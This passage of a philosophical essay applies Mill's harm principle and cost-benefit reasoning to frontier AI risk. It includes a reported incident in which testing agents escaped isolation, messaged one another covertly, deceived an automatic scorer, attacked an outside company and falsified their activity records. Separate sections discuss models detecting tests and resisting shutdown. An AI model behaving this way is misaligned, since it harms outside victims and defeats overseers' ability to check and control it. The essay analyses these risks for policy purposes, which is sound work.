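Rowe's own argument against treating risk as harm uses a lottery machine with twenty tumbling balls. If number 13 comes out, a gun fires at Adam, who suspects nothing. If the risk harms him, there should be some moment at which it does so. It cannot be before the machine starts, when there is no risk yet, or after the ball has dropped, when the outcome is settled, so it must be while the balls are tumbling. But suppose a perfect predictor tells someone looking after Adam's interests that 13 will not come out. That person would not pay a penny to stop the machine. Rowe concludes that the risk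 itself does nothing to Adam, though setting up the machine clearly wrongs him. Stefansson (2024), in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, replies that an objective risk can be a harm, given an appropriate understanding of objective probability.

Rowe may well be right about harm, but no regulator has a perfect predictor. A guardian who knew only that there were twenty balls and a loaded gun would rightly give up a great deal to stop the machine. Anyone deciding in advance whether to restrain a dangerous activity is in the same position, which is a reason to judge such restraint by the evidence available at the time.

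Bowen adds an arithmetical objection that applies to every version of the view that risk is harm. Suppose one person faces a 50% chance of an electric shock that is a harm of 100 units, and another faces a 25% chance of the same shock. If risk is a harm in proportion to its probability, they suffer 50 and 25 units from exposure alone. If both then receive the shock, their totals are 150 and 125. But it seems wrong to say one ended up worse off than the other, since both suffered the same shock.

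Finkelstein's solution, which Placani adopts, is that when the shock comes, the larger harm absorbs the harm of the risk, as a plant includes the seed it grew from. Both victims then end at 100. Bowen answers that the same shock has now made one of them worse off by only 50 units and the other by 75. Avoiding this result would require explaining why a harm that exists when the shock does not come should vanish when it does, and he doubts that anybody can.

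If risk is not a harm, Shooter's conduct must be wrong for some other reason. Bowen suggests that people have a right against being put where they could easily have been injured, as well as a right against injury itself. He borrows an image from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, in which one ball is balanced on the tip of a cone and another lies at the bottom of a hole. Both may stay where they are, but a breath of wind would move the one on the cone. Shooter put Target in a position like that of the ball on the cone. In a follow-up paper, Bowen adds that if Target learned what had happened, she would feel wronged herself, as well as thinking that Shooter had acted wrongly. On Feinberg's definition, Target would then have suffered a wrong but no harm, like the owner of the empty house whose bed a stranger slept in.

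A risk can also harm people who learn about it, by frightening them and making them change their plans. Maheshwari (2021), in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, separates the claim that risk is in itself a loss of well-being from the claim that it has harmful consequences such as distress, and finds only the second plausible. Many people are already anxious about AI, so some of this harm has presumably happened. But this harm would be a poor basis for restraint, since anxious people could then stop any activity that frightened them, however safe it was.

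Mill's principle can justify restraining risky conduct even if risk is not itself a harm. Bowen reads him as allowing restraint only where the restricted conduct "would have been harmful to others". On that reading, nobody could stop Shooter when the chamber was going to be empty. But Mill accepts probability of damage as a ground for interfering, and his principle concerns the purpose for which people use power. Someone who takes the revolver from Shooter before she fires is trying to prevent a harm, whether or not the chamber is loaded. Punishing her afterwards is a little harder to justify, since there is no harm left to prevent that night. A Millian can say the penalty deters other people from playing, just as punishing drunk policemen helps deter other policemen from getting drunk.

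### The objection from driving

Everybody imposes risks on other people. Placani remarks that driving, eating, walking and sometimes even talking can be risky. If each of these risks were a forbidden harm, or violated a right that nobody may override, no one would be allowed to drive to work.

The philosophers who treat risk as a harm mostly respond by narrowing the claim. Placani limits hers to intentional risks that raise the chance of harm by more than a trivial amount. Oberdiek concedes that a trap in a remote forest takes nothing from a man who spends his working life in the city. The objection is more troublesome for Finkelstein. Most pedestrians would rather not have cars near them, so on her view every careful driver does each of them a small harm. A defender could accept this and add that the benefits of driving outweigh such harms. Bowen, who does not think risk is a harm, also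 limits the right to safety he defends to cases where the possible loss is serious enough to put someone else under a duty.

Mill can answer without these qualifications. We know from accident records that even sober drivers sometimes kill pedestrians, so driving carries a definite risk and falls outside the province of liberty, but this is only the first step of his test. Driving is a poor precedent for a developer who wants no rules, because drivers need a licence, must keep to a speed limit, and can lose that licence for driving drunk even if they hit no one.

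## Whether the risks of frontier AI are definite enough

Accident records make it easy to call driving a definite risk. No such records exist for AI catastrophes, so some critics conclude that governments should not restrict AI development to prevent one. Their arguments are strongest against forecasts of human extinction. Evidence about hacking and about AI systems that act against their developers' intentions is different in kind from those forecasts, and it grew quickly in 2026.

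### Extinction forecasts as a basis for policy

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that estimates of the chance of extinction from AI are guesses, and that governments should not act on them. They consider whether a forecaster could convince a sceptic with past observations, a theory, or a record of good forecasts.

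Most estimates of risk come from past observations. An insurer predicts a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, called a reference class. Someone always has to choose the class, but in car insurance a different choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. For extinction caused by AI, the proposed reference classes include the extinction of other species, the Industrial Revolution, and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps us predict whether someone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it.

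A theory can sometimes make up for missing observations. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help to show how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies long enough to ruin agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable theory for AI, because its danger depends on technical progress and on how people govern it.

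That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which participants spent months trying to change one another's minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster, meaning someone with a strong record of forecasting on questions such as geopolitical events, put it at 0.38%. Within the groups, a quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more and a quarter said 0.25% or less, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero. Few participants changed their minds, even though the tournament offered them money for persuading others.

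Later figures have not settled the matter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. It also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%. These numbers are hard to compare with the tournament's, because the survey question assumed that very capable AI had already arrived and Amodei's estimate covers more than extinction.

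Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a track record can show which forecasters to trust, partly because ordinary scoring would not expose one who exaggerates remote dangers. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event. F always reports it. G does too, unless it is below a floor, ε, of 1%, in which case G reports 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two disagree about only one event in a hundred, and then by no more than a percentage point. G's average score is worse by an amount proportional to ε² under the logarithmic rule and ε³ under the Brier rule, the two standard formulas for grading such forecasts. These differences are so small compared with chance variation that telling F from G would take on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts (a hundred million) under the logarithmic rule and 1/ε⁶ (a trillion) under the Brier rule.

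The calculation is correct, but it is a weaker reason for doubt than it seems, because G's forecasts don't all have to be graded together. One could check only the events to which G gave 1%. If G had given 1% to five hundred events whose real chance was one in a million, G's forecasts would imply that about five should have happened, but almost certainly none would have. Their other reason for doubt is harder to answer. A forecaster who passed this check would have done so on events such as coups or floods, and that record might not carry over to AI.

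They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule also encourages high estimates, because a forecaster who gives no chance to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. A forecaster with only a vague range in mind therefore does better to report the high end.

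Narayanan and Kapoor object to the state using these forecasts to justify restrictions, though not to academics or companies using them. They argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". A government that stopped companies from publishing model weights, for example, would disadvantage everyone who benefits from open models, and would owe them a stronger justification than a hunch.

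Mill would agree about the explanation, but his principle does not require every reasonable person to accept it. His example is a man convicted of drunken violence, whom society may penalise for getting drunk again even if he reasonably believes that he has reformed. The authorities need evidence about him, whether or not he agrees with what they conclude from it.

*Not Even Wrong*, a 2026 essay from the Cosmos Institute, a non-profit concerned with philosophy and AI, makes a related argument by contrasting AI forecasts with the work of John Graunt. Graunt, a London merchant, calculated from parish records in 1662 that about 36 in every 100 children born in the city died before they were six. Anyone could check his sums, and the next year's records would have shown if he was badly wrong. Nothing similar can correct a "P(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.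 Someone who says 30% can't be proved wrong by either outcome, because she thought a good one was more likely but also warned of a bad one.

This is a fair complaint about middling estimates, but extreme ones are easier to test. The Cosmos Institute reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting AI development, puts his estimate at 95% or higher. A century of peaceful coexistence with superintelligent machines would count heavily against that estimate, but this evidence would come much too late to help a legislator.

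The essay's more useful idea is a distinction between "proximate" estimates, such as how often a model deceives its testers, and "ultimate" ones, such as the chance of extinction. Early in the COVID pandemic, epidemiologists could measure hospital admissions, and they had tested models for estimating from them what share of infected people would die. AI researchers can measure rates of deception, but no tested model connects those rates to the chance of extinction. The Cosmos Institute therefore proposes that researchers make narrower claims that evidence could disprove, and that governments rely on methods they already use under uncertainty, such as starting with cheap, reversible measures.

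### Acting without a reliable number

Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. This is also a forecast about extinction, with no better reference class or theory behind it. If such forecasts are too unreliable to justify restricting AI, this one cannot justify leaving it alone. This objection does not apply to the essay's more modest advice, which is to favour policies that suit a range of possible risks and do some good even if the danger is negligible. A prudent government would also want to know how those policies would perform if the danger were large.

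A state that lets an AI company go ahead with its next model needs some reason to think the public does not need protection. The company's managers act on their own belief that the model is safe enough, which reasonable people can also reject, and the public suffers if the managers are mistaken. If the company endangered only itself, the state could leave it alone without justification, because doing so would take away nobody's freedom.

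Personal probabilities can still help people make decisions. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in ten and another puts it at one in a million. An AI-run cyberattack then shuts down a country's power grid for a day. The second adviser raises the estimate to one in a thousand, while the first, who expected something of the kind, hardly changes theirs. A minister who had both sets of numbers would learn which adviser's view had fitted events better, even though neither number came from a reference class. Multiplying a tiny probability by the value of all future lives and basing policy on the result is much more doubtful, and is one of the uses of such estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor most object to.

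Mill does not require a numerical probability of harm. He would punish a policeman for being drunk on duty without knowing how often this hurts anyone. P(doom) is also the wrong measure for Mill's principle, which concerns what a particular person's or company's conduct may do to others. P(doom) covers everybody's AI development at once and includes a guess about how governments will respond, so someone might give a low figure because she expects strict regulation.

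Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether anyone would take seriously an unexplained forecast of an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years. Nobody should, because it comes with no evidence of anything specific. If telescopes showed a spacecraft approaching, there would still be no reference class of past landings, but a government would be foolish to wait for one before acting. On the most plausible reading of Mill, a risk is definite only if there is evidence of something specific, such as those telescope pictures, and there is now such evidence for some of the dangers of frontier AI.

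### Hacking

Hacking is the easiest of these dangers to test, because a model can carry out a whole attack on a simulated network without hurting anyone. The UK government's AI Security Institute built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

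That network was small and weakly defended. The institute then built Zero Energy, a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run without human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

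The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9 points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also disabled the models' safeguards, so the result shows what someone could do after bypassing the safeguards or stealing the weights, but not what an ordinary customer could do. Published models have recently trailed the best ones by less than a year, and if that continues, anyone may soon be able to download a similar model.

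Tests on real software and hardware give a more mixed picture. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated hard, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". In OpenAI's safety framework, a model's cyber ability is "Critical" if, for example, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI said before Astra's release that it could not rule this out.

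Forecasts of AI hacking ability have worked better than forecasts of extinction, in that events have been able to correct them. At least on this question, the forecasts underestimated progress. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded the earlier projections as well, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

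Criminals are also using AI against real organisations. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that, in September 2026, attacks had not yet risen in step with the record number of flaws that software makers were fixing. Two months later Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but that the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). AI had made familiar attacks faster and cheaper, often with the help of openly available models.

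So the risk of AI-assisted hacking is definite in each of the senses that fit Mill's text. People can describe the damage and how it would happen, the victims are organisations and their customers, who have a right not to be robbed or shut down, and there is good evidence from both tests and real attacks. It is less certain whether hacking could kill people on a large scale. To do that, it would probably have to disable something like hospitals or the power supply. The agency's chief expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, according to NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), but such an attack could cause anything from a brief power cut to thousands of deaths.

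### The Hugging Face break-in

People chose the targets in the attacks that the agency described. But in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) could exploit software flaws, hundreds of them attacked a target that nobody had given them. They broke into Hugging Face, an outside company whose platform developers use to share AI models.

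OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had discovered a way to exchange messages. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over several days, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

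The cause was a mundane mistake in the test that made some of the tasks impossible. Agents given those tasks looked for other ways to get a passing score. They divided up the work of deceiving the automatic scorer, and the attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. Agents joined in even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Some also worked out how to falsify the records of what they had done, and about 7% of the records the investigators evaluated contained falsified passages, all small.

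Wijk and colleagues acknowledge several limits on their work. They spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period they could examine and could remove confidential information from their report. They had to rely on AI tools that often made mistakes to read more than a thousand very long records. They also say that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some of their drafting decisions. These limits cast little doubt on the main finding, since OpenAI has itself published a report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face.

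The incident weakens the defence that fears about AI in general are no evidence about a particular developer. OpenAI is now more like Mill's convicted drinker. It has said that Astra took no part in the attack, and it might add that each new model should start with a clean record. But the harm principle applies to people and companies, and OpenAI is still the company that ran the test. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords or keys.

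The risk that AI agents will damage outsiders during testing or internal use is therefore definite too. Such damage has already happened to an identifiable victim, before the developer sold anything. Developers may be able to reduce the risk by isolating their tests properly, but Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports a warning from researchers that better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

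### Biological weapons

Biological misuse is at least as easy to describe as hacking. A model might help someone with little training make and release a dangerous pathogen. The victims would have a clear right not to be harmed this way, and the release could kill far more people than most cyberattacks.

Evidence that AI could help someone carry out a chemical or biological attack is hard to gather, because nobody can safely test the whole attack. The AI Security Institute examines models' abilities in chemistry and biology, but testers can check only some of the steps, such as whether a model corrects a beginner's mistakes in the laboratory. A high score on such tests would not show whether the same person could obtain the materials, work undetected and spread what they made.

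This risk is specific in Mill's sense, but the strength of the evidence has to be judged for each model. Whether the risk is definite depends on how much the model adds to what a determined person could already do with textbooks and the internet. If a company's own trials showed that beginners got much further with its model than without it, the risk would be definite even though nobody had made a weapon. However frightening the subject, a model that only repeated what is in an undergraduate textbook would not pose a definite risk.

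### Extinction through loss of control

Much more would have to go wrong than at Hugging Face for AI systems to end humanity. They would have to pursue aims incompatible with human survival and defeat people's attempts to stop them. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) explain why some experts think this could happen. Training rewards a system for its behaviour, but developers largely don't know why it behaves as it does, so a system that behaves well in training may behave differently afterwards. Frontier models can often detect when someone is testing them. A superintelligent system might also resist human control without any hostility towards people, because almost any aim is easier to achieve if the system has more resources and isn't switched off.

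Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether such a system's aims would conflict with human ones. They quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40% saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, though an AI system could seek power without coming close to wiping out humanity.

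The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that, by hypothesis, people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, and biological warfare later became a real danger. This is a good answer to someone who dismisses the threat as science fiction, but it does not make the threat definite, since many things that people once found hard to conceive of have never appeared.

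Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want an international halt, are much more worried. They argue that developers cannot adjust a model's weights by hand to give it a chosen goal, and that current models already cheat and lie to users despite their makers' best efforts. They add that accepting even a 10% chance of extinction would be wholly out of line with how societies treat other dangers, such as nuclear accidents, where regulators guard strictly against risks hundreds of times less likely. The 10% is the kind of figure that Narayanan and Kapoor criticise, a summary of expert opinion with no tested model behind it, so the comparison is less powerful than it would be if both probabilities were equally well founded.

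Someone could think extinction is quite likely within a few decades and still regard today's models as low-risk. For that person, the danger of extinction is a reason to restrain the training of future models but only a weak reason to withdraw those already on sale.

The Hugging Face attack has made some of this less speculative. One of the investigators, writing for Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. The attack is evidence that agents will break rules, cooperate without permission and tamper with the records that people use to check on them. But these agents were trying to get a passing score in a badly built test, so the attack is not evidence that they want power for its own sake or could withstand a determined effort to shut them down.

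The risk of extinction through loss of control is therefore "definite" in only some senses. The outcome is specific and everyone alive is an assignable victim, but the route to it is vague in places, with good evidence for the early steps and much less for the later ones. If "definite" requires good evidence that the conduct could cause this particular damage, the risk is not yet definite, though it is much better supported than a fear based only on fiction. A reader who gives more weight to experts' warnings could reasonably disagree.

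A company cannot avoid all state restraint by showing that P(doom) is a guess. Mill first asks whether conduct threatens other people's interests, and building and testing highly capable agents already does so through hacking and escapes, even if the risk of extinction is zero. How far the restraints may go is still in dispute. The Hugging Face attack is enough to justify considering a rule that makes developers isolate their tests, but a halt lasting decades would be very hard to defend unless the possibility of extinction is also given some weight.

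## Weighing probability, severity and the value of the conduct

The first step of Mill's test does not distinguish between a rule that makes developers isolate their tests and a decades-long halt, since both are preventive restraints. The second step addresses how much risk justifies how much interference, but Mill offers little guidance there beyond an appeal to the general welfare. *Ethics of selective restriction of liberty in a pandemic* (2021) identifies the same gap in arguments about COVID-19. An infected person endangers others, so the harm principle permits some restriction but does not settle whether to isolate the sick or lock down a whole country.

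### Feinberg's rules

Feinberg did more than anyone to fill this gap. He turned the harm principle into a positive claim, quoted in *Coercive public health policies need context-specific ethical justifications*, that there is always a good reason for a criminal law if it would probably prevent harm to others and probably no other means is "equally effective at no greater cost to other values". His essay *The Interest in Liberty on the Scales* extends the principle to laws that prevent an "unreasonable risk of harm", so a legislator needs to know what makes a risk unreasonable.

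Feinberg's answer is in *Harm to Others*, the first volume of *The moral limits of the criminal law* (1984), where he gives legislators a set of "mediating maxims" for applying the principle to difficult cases. Four of them concern risk:

- The graver a possible harm is, the less probable it has to be to justify prohibiting the conduct.
- The more probable a harm is, the less grave it has to be.
- Gravity and probability together make up the size of a risk, and the larger the risk, the less reasonable it is to accept it.
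- The more valuable the conduct is, to the person doing it and to others, the more reasonable it is to run the risk.

Brink remarks in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the threshold for acting on a risk should vary inversely with the magnitude of the harm. For example, the police would clear a building for a 1% chance of a bomb but not for a 1% chance of a stink bomb. The value of the conduct also affects how much risk is acceptable, which is why an ambulance may break a speed limit that a joyrider may not.

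The rules specify which way each consideration counts but not how much. Someone who wants a ten-year halt to AI development and someone who wants no new laws could both accept all four. When Feinberg discusses offensive conduct, he writes that in hard cases there is "no substitute for judgment", and he admits that the maxims deprive the harm principle of "all semblance of factual simplicity and normative neutrality".

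### A threshold for restraint

One can still estimate how probable a catastrophe would have to be for a given restraint to be worth its burden. The American judge Learned Hand made a similar comparison in 1947 to decide whether a barge owner had been negligent. In his view, an owner is negligent if he fails to take a precaution whose burden is smaller than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss.

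Let p be the probability that some conduct leads to catastrophe if nobody restrains it, and L the loss if it does. The expected loss is then p × L. A restraint that removes a share r of the risk leaves an expected loss of (1 − r) × p × L, and it also has a cost, C. The restraint does more good than harm if

p × r × L > C, or equivalently p > C / (r × L).

Suppose that L is 8.2 billion lives, roughly everyone alive, and that the restraint costs the equivalent of 100,000 lives, or $1 trillion if a government would pay $10 million to prevent one death. If the restraint removes half the risk, it is worth having when p is above about 1 in 41,000. If it removes only a hundredth, p has to be above about 1 in 820. These inputs are invented, and nobody has measured r or C for a real AI law.

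Even so, the arithmetic helps show what a disagreement is about. Two legislators who both put p at 1 in 10,000 should support the first restraint and oppose the second, because only their opinion of the law differs between the two cases. Public arguments about AI risk are mostly about p, but r matters just as much.

It is easy to misuse the formula by choosing a p and a C that cover different conduct. The median superforecaster's estimate of extinction from AI by 2100, 0.38%, is about 1 in 260, which is above both thresholds. But that estimate covers every developer for most of a century. If the risk were spread evenly over 500 future models, each would carry about 1 in 130,000, which is below both. A legislator who used that smaller figure would also have to count only the loss from restraining one model, which would presumably be far less than 100,000 lives.

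The same formula can be applied to smaller harms in dollars. Suppose a developer's careless tests have a one-in-five chance of leading to a break-in that does $1 billion of damage, and that isolating the tests properly would cost $10 million and halve that chance. A rule requiring isolation would save an expected $100 million, ten times its cost. A legislator could support it without believing that extinction is possible.

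Passing the test is not enough to justify a restraint if a milder one would do nearly as well. *Good reasons to vaccinate* (2020) proposes that extra coercion should be proportionate to the extra benefit it brings over the next best option. Suppose that a testing rule would remove a fifth of an extinction risk but cause 2,000 deaths, and that a pause would remove half of the risk but cause 100,000 deaths. Compared with doing nothing, the pause is justified only if the probability of extinction is above 1 in 41,000. Compared with the testing rule, the pause removes a further 30% of the original risk and causes a further 98,000 deaths, so the threshold rises to about 1 in 25,000.

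A utilitarian does not have to make every decision by a calculation like this. Brink notes that even Bentham, who proposed measuring pleasures and pains by their intensity and duration, did not assume that such estimates would always be reliable, or that people should always try to maximise happiness directly. The formula is probably best used to check an existing argument. It helps much less when nobody can estimate p to within a factor of a thousand, and a great deal then depends on who bears the burden of proof.

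### When rivals carry on

The quantity r is where the familiar complaint about rivals belongs, since stopping one company may remove very little of the danger.

Suppose that one leading company puts off training its next model by six weeks to improve its security, while its competitors carry on. The company's own model arrives six weeks late, but dangerous capabilities might arrive somewhere in the world only two or three days later than they would have otherwise. (These figures are invented too.)

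Because r is a share of the risk, converting two or three extra days into a value of r requires a guess about how much risk extra time would remove. If a further year of preparation would remove a tenth of the risk, and every day helped equally, two and a half days would remove about 0.07%. This estimate leaves out anything the company itself achieves in the six weeks. For example, better security might stop a thief from copying its weights, which would help even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same date.

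Rivals reduce C as well as r, though people who use the argument about rivals tend to forget this. If competitors will supply the same abilities three days later, patients waiting for an AI-designed drug will wait about three days longer. Most of the remaining C is the restrained company's lost business and the expense of enforcement. If r and C both fall to a hundredth of what they were, the threshold for p does not change. A very small r therefore does not by itself show that restraining one company is pointless, though it does show that C needs to be small too.

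The more serious possibility is that r is negative. If the restrained company is the most careful one, restraining it lets companies that take more risks get ahead. No value of p can then justify the restraint, and the more dangerous the technology is, the worse the restraint becomes. People who are very worried about AI therefore have the most reason to care which companies a rule binds. A rule that bound every leading developer would avoid this problem, but it would also cause a real delay in the benefits, so C would rise along with r.

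Restraining one developer can reduce some risks even if its rivals are unrestrained. If a law requires OpenAI to isolate its tests, for example, OpenAI's agents are less likely to break into another company, whatever other developers' agents do. The argument that restraining one developer achieves little while its rivals continue applies to dangers that any single developer could create for everyone. It does not give a government grounds to dismiss ordinary safety rules.

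### What a delay would cost

Feinberg's last rule requires us to weigh the benefits of AI too, and they could be very large. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that more capable AI would lead to treatments that prevented 1% of those deaths. A one-year delay would then result in about 600,000 additional deaths. A restraint that caused this delay but halved the risk of extinction would be worth the delay only if p were above about 1 in 6,800.

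An enthusiast might expect AI to prevent half of all deaths. A ten-year halt would then mean 300 million deaths that AI would have prevented, and the threshold for the same reduction in risk would rise to about 1 in 14. The enthusiast could put the chance of AI killing everyone at 5% and still consistently oppose the halt. It would be wrong to call this position reckless without first disputing the medical forecast, which has no better track record than the forecasts of extinction.

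These figures may overstate the loss from a halt. They count lives, so ten more years for an 80-year-old offset the death of a child. If a typical beneficiary would gain ten years and a typical victim of extinction would lose forty, counting years instead of lives divides C by four, and the enthusiast's threshold falls to about 1 in 55. Many of the benefits also need not be delayed, because a halt to training larger general-purpose models would leave today's models in use and let researchers keep building specialised systems for designing drugs.

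The weighing also depends on how the conduct is described. Fried (2012), in *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts*, counts the level of precaution as part of the act, so that driving at 50 miles an hour is one act and driving at 65 is another. The value of driving at 65 rather than 50 is only the value of arriving a little sooner. Similarly, a developer that objects to isolating its tests can count only the time and money it would save by not isolating them, not the value of every future medicine. The whole value of the technology is relevant only to a restraint that would stop the technology.

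### Objections to adding up

The formula adds together gains and losses that fall on different people. Utilitarians accept this, but many philosophers and lawyers think it is the wrong way to decide who may endanger whom. A person may sensibly accept a painful operation for better health later. Keating, in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, objects that cost-benefit analysis treats society as if it were one such person, when some people suffer the injuries and others enjoy the profits.

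Keating argues that avoiding serious physical harm should take priority over providing benefits. Death, disability and disease take away abilities that people need whatever their aims are, whereas most benefits help only with particular aims. Exceptional hand-eye coordination is essential to an elite tennis player and mostly wasted on a law professor. He finds this priority in American law, which uses three standards of precaution:

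- **Cost-justified precaution** reduces a risk until the next precaution would cost more than the harm it prevents.
- **Feasible precaution** reduces a significant risk as far as possible without endangering the activity's long-term survival. The Clean Air Act takes this approach to hazardous pollutants.
- **The safe-level standard** reduces a risk until no significant danger of devastating injury remains, whatever the cost. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 requires "reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from pesticide residue on food, with a further margin for infants and children.

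The legal scholars Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner deny that anyone has found a respectable moral theory behind the feasibility standard, as Keating reports in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?* (2018). Keating thinks the asymmetry between harms and benefits supplies one. Mill might have had some sympathy with Keating's view, since he calls security "the most vital of all interests" in *Utilitarianism*.

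Keating's priority would change what goes into C. Cheaper software and more convenient shopping would count for little against a significant risk of death, even if they were worth trillions of dollars. Medicines would still count, because disease disables people just as accidents do. Keating does frame the question as what people owe one another when they impose risks, and failing to cure someone may be less bad than killing him, but it is hard to believe the difference is so great that no number of cures could matter.

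The order of Keating's standards can also change when the harm is extinction. The cost-justified standard is normally the most permissive of the three, though he concedes in his notes that this may not always hold. Suppose that developers had taken every feasible precaution and a 1% chance of killing everyone remained. The feasibility standard would let them continue, because the only further precaution would be to stop. The cost-justified standard would close the industry, because the expected loss would be 82 million lives, unless closing it would do more harm than that. Someone with Keating's concerns should therefore prefer the safe-level standard for extinction risks and keep the feasibility standard for risks that don't threaten everybody.

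The strength of the priority also matters. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) argues that theories giving some reasons infinitely more weight than others risk becoming irrelevant to decisions, absurdly demanding or paradoxical once probabilities are involved. If avoiding any risk of death always came before any benefit, nobody could drive to a concert. Ignoring probabilities below some level, say 1 in 1,000, would avoid that result, but it would also allow a company to release ten models that each carried a 1-in-2,000 risk, even though together they carried a risk of about 1 in 200. Keating avoids the worst of these problems because he treats safety as worth only a limited loss of efficiency.

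Fried doubts that critics of adding up have any workable alternative. She argues that most of them forbid conduct that harms others and breaches a duty of care. The harm condition cannot separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, because imposing a risk and causing a harm are the same conduct seen before and after the event. For example, a careful driver who kills a child has done what every other careful driver does. The duty of care could separate these risks, but only if someone explains what it requires, and Fried finds that critics either don't explain it or end up comparing costs and benefits. She attributes part of the problem to the habit of testing moral principles on imaginary rescues, where the victims are identifiable and their deaths certain, although neither is true of ordinary decisions about risk.

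Keating's feasibility standard seems to be a real alternative, since it can demand precautions that cost more than the harm they prevent. Fried could answer that it still trades lives against the survival of an industry. She uses "aggregation" so broadly, covering even methods that give extra weight to the worst off, that it would be hard for any usable rule not to count as aggregation. Her more modest claim, that a rule for risky conduct has to make some kind of comparison, is very hard to deny.

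This dispute may matter less for extinction than for pollution or car accidents. Some philosophers who reject adding up compare individuals' complaints one at a time, ignoring how many people share each complaint. When a danger threatens everyone equally, this method can give the same answer as adding up. In the first example above, 100,000 deaths among 8.2 billion people is a 1-in-82,000 chance of death for each person. A restraint that halves the risk of extinction lowers each person's chance of death by half of p. Each person therefore gains from the restraint exactly when p is above 1 in 41,000, as before.

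The two methods give different answers when the benefits are unequal, and comparing individuals may then favour the developer. Suppose a woman with a fatal illness has a one-in-ten chance that faster AI research would produce a cure in time. She stands to lose much more from a delay than any single person stands to lose from a 1-in-1,000 risk of extinction. If the number of people affected does not matter, her complaint outweighs everyone else's. I doubt most critics of cost-benefit analysis intend this result, and it is a reason not to assume that refusing to add up harms and benefits across people leads to more caution.

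### Paying for the risk

Another way to respect the people at risk would be to let a developer proceed if it pays them. Fried warns against confusing the question of which risks the state should allow with the question of who should bear the loss when an allowed risk turns out badly. McCarthy observes in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* that some risks are permissible only with the consent of the person exposed, while others are permissible without it, sometimes with a duty to compensate anyone who is hurt.

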